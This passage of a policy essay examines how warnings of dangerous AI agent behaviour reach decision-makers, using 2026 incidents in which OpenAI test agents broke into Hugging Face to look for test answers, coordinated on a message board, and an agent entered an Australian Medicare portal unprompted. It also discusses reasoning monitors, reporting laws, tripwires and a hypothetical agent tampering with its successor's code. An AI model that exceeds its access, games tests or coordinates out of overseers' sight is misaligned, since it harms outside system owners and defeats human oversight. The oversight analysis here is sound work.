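Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to transform society, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* they argue that the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove this constraint. Two of them set out an earlier form of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. Those inventions changed almost everything, but only as people rebuilt factories, offices and habits around them.

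METR's *Notes* describe one of its studies, from March 2026, of AI-written code that had passed a standard set of automated tests. The people who maintained the software would have rejected roughly half of it. A company that adopts AI for such work still needs people to review the results, and it can't train or hire them as fast as test scores rise. Even a sudden jump in a model's abilities may therefore reach the wider economy gradually.

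The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is weaker for AI research itself. A developer can use a new model on its own code the day training finishes, without having to persuade customers, change laws or retrain a profession. The need for experiments and computing power may still hold back AI research, as Davidson says, but slow adoption elsewhere would not. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and want evidence on the prospects for AI that improves itself.

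Analysts trying to warn of harm from AI can ask how many people would have to change what they do before it occurs. Mass unemployment would require thousands of employers to reorganise their work, and analysts could watch them do it. A cyberattack needs only one capable group with access to a model. Slow organisations are a danger in that case, because attackers can adopt a new tool in an afternoon while defenders have to repair old systems. Epoch AI expects that wide access to skills like those of Mythos would force organisations to fix flaws much faster. A hospital that installs security updates twice a year could stay exposed for up to six months after a fix came out, and throughout that time attackers could use a model to turn the known flaw into a working attack.

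## From signs of AI danger to decisions

The first people able to notice an AI agent doing something dangerous usually work for the company running it. Their warning has to reach someone who can stop the agent, and sometimes another company or a government as well. Two incidents in 2026 show how long this can take.

### Eight weeks to an alert

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent had reached the internet without permission and that agents were leaving messages for one another. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The people leading the response did not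 know about the agents' message board or understand how much it mattered. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed.

The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the connection the next day.

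In that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already stopped it by the time the two teams made contact. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI did find the agents itself, but only after Hugging Face had.

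As with the 9/11 hijackers, different people had different pieces of the information. OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident.

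### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

In the second, slower incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

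| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
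| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching records of billions of training and test runs. It then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am and waited about 35 hours. The agency's staff spent several days checking the flaw before the news reached the prime minister's office. The government had made the breach public by 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

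OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, so the delay may have done no harm. But the flaw was still there in September, and anyone else who found it during those nearly three months could have used it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted more facts before speaking to those affected, and now believed that "it is better to inform even with partial information". OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its handling of the matter.

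A company can reasonably delay a public announcement until somebody has fixed the flaw, since the announcement may help attackers. But that risk doesn't justify delaying notice to the system's owner, who needs to know only which system the agent entered, when, and roughly how.

The Australian government accounted for nine of the 92 days of delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that official procedures worked for malicious hacking but were not built to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new this one was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the portal. The software flaw was ordinary, and looked ordinary to a security team, but the agent had, unusually, exploited it without being told to.

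### What a reporting deadline would change

Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

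| Rule | Time allowed for a first report | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
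| New York | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

All these periods start when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, so even the EU's five-day limit would have changed nothing.

In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule that covered the breach and required notice to Australia would have moved the email from 10 September to about 15 August. That would have cut 26 days from the 83 that passed before anyone in Australia heard. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI had the incident on record, but a duty to monitor agents while they work might have.

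The laws' deadlines also apply to fewer incidents than one might expect. California's definition mostly requires death or injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether either incident qualified. The EU's act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release.

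The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, has a similar gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down its most powerful models. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced it, but according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. The mismatch is probably because the bill was drafted before the incident was disclosed.

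A wider definition could instead produce more reports than analysts can read carefully. If a company reviewed a billion runs and one in a million contained something reportable, the government would receive 1,000 reports. Ten analysts who each needed a day per report would take 100 working days to read them, and would probably start skimming well before the end. A sensible rule would require an immediate call when an agent reaches somebody else's system or defeats a safety control, and accept quarterly totals for the rest, which would still show whether such behaviour was becoming more common.

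### Thresholds, tests and audits

Capability thresholds are meant to prompt precautions earlier than incident reports, which come after something has gone wrong. Large developers publish safety frameworks that tie precautions to what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels for each danger it tracks. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

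A threshold works only if somebody measures the relevant ability, and measuring it can be dangerous. OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. It ran the July test with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have, because it wanted to see everything the models could do. The agents escaped from the test.

OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. This is a better use of a threshold because the precaution starts before anyone knows whether the model will misbehave.

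But the company still decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. As described earlier, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed an early-warning threshold in the company's framework. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

Government testers independently assess what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute had already found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain complex hacking operations over long periods, a finding OpenAI cited in its July disclosure. The institute's tests gave fair warning of this ability, but they could not show that agents inside OpenAI were already using it. Outside testers also would not normally see a model that the company never planned to release.

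*Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that the US government has no oversight of what AI developers' internal models can do. In early 2026, these models were about two months ahead of public ones. California requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But if an AI agent escaped, the state emergency office might not receive the next summary until three months later, when it could do little in response.

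The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

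An auditor could compare a company's internal incident log with what it told outsiders, and so find unreported incidents that the other arrangements miss. In August 2026, that comparison would have revealed a breach of an Australian government website that nobody had reported to Australia. Any warning would depend on what the auditor may disclose and to whom. If the findings go only to the company's board, an affected government will learn no more than it does now.

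### Getting the evidence out

Companies have reasons to underreport incidents, since an incident can bring lawsuits, new rules and lost customers. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by CNAS, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose harm to outsiders than incidents inside their own systems. After the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI employee told *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

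A company that searches carefully for incidents can also seem worse than its rivals. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. To judge from these statements which company's agents behave better, somebody would also have to compare how many runs each company had and how thoroughly it searched them.

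A company may also overstate its model's abilities, since calling it a formidable hacker advertises it and may help the company argue for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in the Hugging Face case, while Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". Both descriptions may be accurate, but an official should still ask for the logs and speak to the victim, which has its own records. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, for a separate investigation of how its models had behaved.

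OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is plausible because voluntary reporting puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors that stay silent. The law could also reward early reports. American pilots who report an accidental violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI companies could punish only late reports, though it should not excuse recklessness.

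Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to have its own sources inside AI companies. They considered three hypothetical emergencies: a company losing control of its AI, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users getting around a released model's safeguards to make biological weapons. In the first, some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to call. They therefore recommended regular government interviews with staff, a hotline staffed by experts, and auditors stationed in the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

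The Medicare record gives a rough idea of how much each of these might help. A staffed hotline would have saved the 35 hours that the email spent in an inbox, and perhaps much of the following week, but it would not have shortened the first 83 days. A resident inspector might have heard about the agents' message board in May, or learned of the breach in August, and asked why the tests were continuing. That assumes the inspector would have seen the importance of what they had found when some of OpenAI's own managers did not. An inspector who talked to every team would at least have had a better chance of seeing it than the leaders of a single security response.

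The US government has not provided the money for inspectors. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. Doing so at six companies would take 30 people and cost $7.5 million a year, at $250,000 each. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main technical office for advanced AI, has an annual budget of about $10 million, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

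One of CNAS's four priorities is to fund that office properly, and the think tank cites proposals of $59 million to $100 million a year. Another is to extend the existing federal oversight framework to powerful internal models. A third is mandatory incident reporting, for which a bill has been before Congress since June. CNAS also wants the reports to describe a company's monitoring systems. This is probably its most useful suggestion, because the longest delays in both cases came before the company understood what its agents had done. The fourth priority is research on making AI systems do what people intend, which would reduce the number of emergencies more than it would improve warning of them.

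### A tripwire agreed in advance

News of OpenAI's late-May sighting reached people who could have stopped the tests, or at least others at their company, but the tests went on. One way to prevent this is a tripwire, an agreement made in advance to take a given action if a given sign appears, unless somebody shows that the sign is false.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. In the most severe cases, its monitoring system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Before this, somebody had to make the case for stopping a run. Now somebody has to make the case for letting it continue. A fuller version might look like this:

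| Part | What the company agrees beforehand |
| --- | --- |
| Indicator | An agent in a sealed test reaches the internet |
| Level | One such alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes |
| Decision-maker | The security engineer on duty, by name, or a named deputy if the engineer does not answer within ten minutes |
| Action | Pause the run at once. Within 24 hours, telephone the owner of any outside system the agent entered, and a named government contact. Restart only with the approval of someone outside the research team |

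Suppose the system raises 240 alerts a year and staff dismiss 216 of them within half an hour. The other 24 lead to pauses, one of which stops a real escape. If each pause wastes $200,000 of computing time, the year's pauses cost $4.8 million. By the cost-loss rule, they are worthwhile if they prevent a loss larger than that, and ten days of OpenAI's search through old records cost more than $4.8 million.

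The engineer on duty will still feel pressure not to pause. In 23 of the 24 cases, colleagues will have lost a day's work for nothing, and they will know who ordered the pause. Managers could ease this pressure by treating the pauses as a planned part of testing.

Alarm fatigue sets in if the alerts multiply. At 20 a day, checking each for half an hour would take ten hours, and tired staff would mark alerts as false without checking them. The company could detect this by planting a few realistic test alerts each month and counting how many the staff dismiss. To reduce the workload, it could improve the filter or hire more people. Raising the level that triggers an alert would be cheaper, so the company should have to get an outsider's agreement before doing that.

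In the real case, such a tripwire could have stopped the run in late May, more than six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But someone might have looked at the first connection, found that the agent had only fetched a harmless page, and decided within 30 minutes that nothing was wrong. The level in the table allows for this because it depends on whether the connection happened, regardless of whether it did any damage.

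Half an hour may also be too long. The agents carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face before it contained them, or about 90 every half hour if spread evenly over four days. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. That would be faster, but staff could no longer clear false alarms first, so in the example above the company would stop 240 runs a year instead of 24.

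Like any indicator list, a tripwire catches only what its designers thought of. The next dangerous agent may do its damage without using the internet, for instance by altering the code of the model that will replace it. Detecting that would still require people who read the records without a checklist.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A company's engineer can stop a test but can't send help to a hospital or question a rival company. A government needs its own official in charge of such decisions. Jen Easterly led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, from 2021 to 2025. In an August 2026 article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), she proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials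 would together review incidents, near misses and new abilities, including foreign ones.

The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signs was, and what to do if it were true. It would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. The assessment would go to one senior White House official with authority to order more tests, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says none of this needs a new agency or a new law.

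The strongest part of Easterly's plan is that it makes a single official responsible. Earlier American warning officers could write an excellent memo that no one acted on. Under this plan, the official who receives the memo has the power to act and is held to blame for failing to. The plan doesn't rest on a law, which is convenient but also a weakness. The United States has closed several warning offices, and a later president could let this one lapse just as easily.

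Her question could also make every danger seem likely, as scenarios did for Tetlock's experts on Canada. The council could ask a few forecasters who did not attend the discussion to estimate the probability of each scenario.

The council also could not discuss what no member knew. If it had met on 15 July 2026, OpenAI's representative could not have raised Hugging Face, because the company had not yet made the connection. Secrecy would limit the council's usefulness afterwards too. Services Australia and Hugging Face would not have been cleared to read a classified American assessment, so the council would need a short unclassified version for anyone whose systems were at risk.

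Easterly argues that the time to prevent a disaster comes before the evidence is complete. Her examples all involve warnings that came true, such as those before the Challenger explosion and the Fukushima meltdown. But acting on incomplete evidence doesn't have to mean doing anything drastic.

An official who read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July knew that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company. The system might have been run by criminals, a foreign government, or an AI developer that had lost track of its own test. The official could have telephoned each leading developer that afternoon and asked it to search its logs for connections to Hugging Face. The calls would have taken a few hours and been useful in all three cases. They might have led OpenAI to its agents three days before the alert did. The agents were still active, and on 19 July they gained administrator access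 to part of OpenAI's research network.

The options get much worse if nobody acts early. RAND's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* treats detection, escalation and containment as separate problems that each need preparation. Another RAND paper that year examined last resorts against an AI system that had spread beyond anyone's control, including electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the internet. Such measures would do enormous damage and might not work. Pausing a test does almost no harm by comparison, even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary.

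Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans with agreed triggers, a clear division of responsibilities between departments, and regular drills. Australia could start with a small drill, sending a realistic notice to the Services Australia inbox at 2.42 one morning without telling the staff on duty, and timing how long the prime minister's office takes to telephone.
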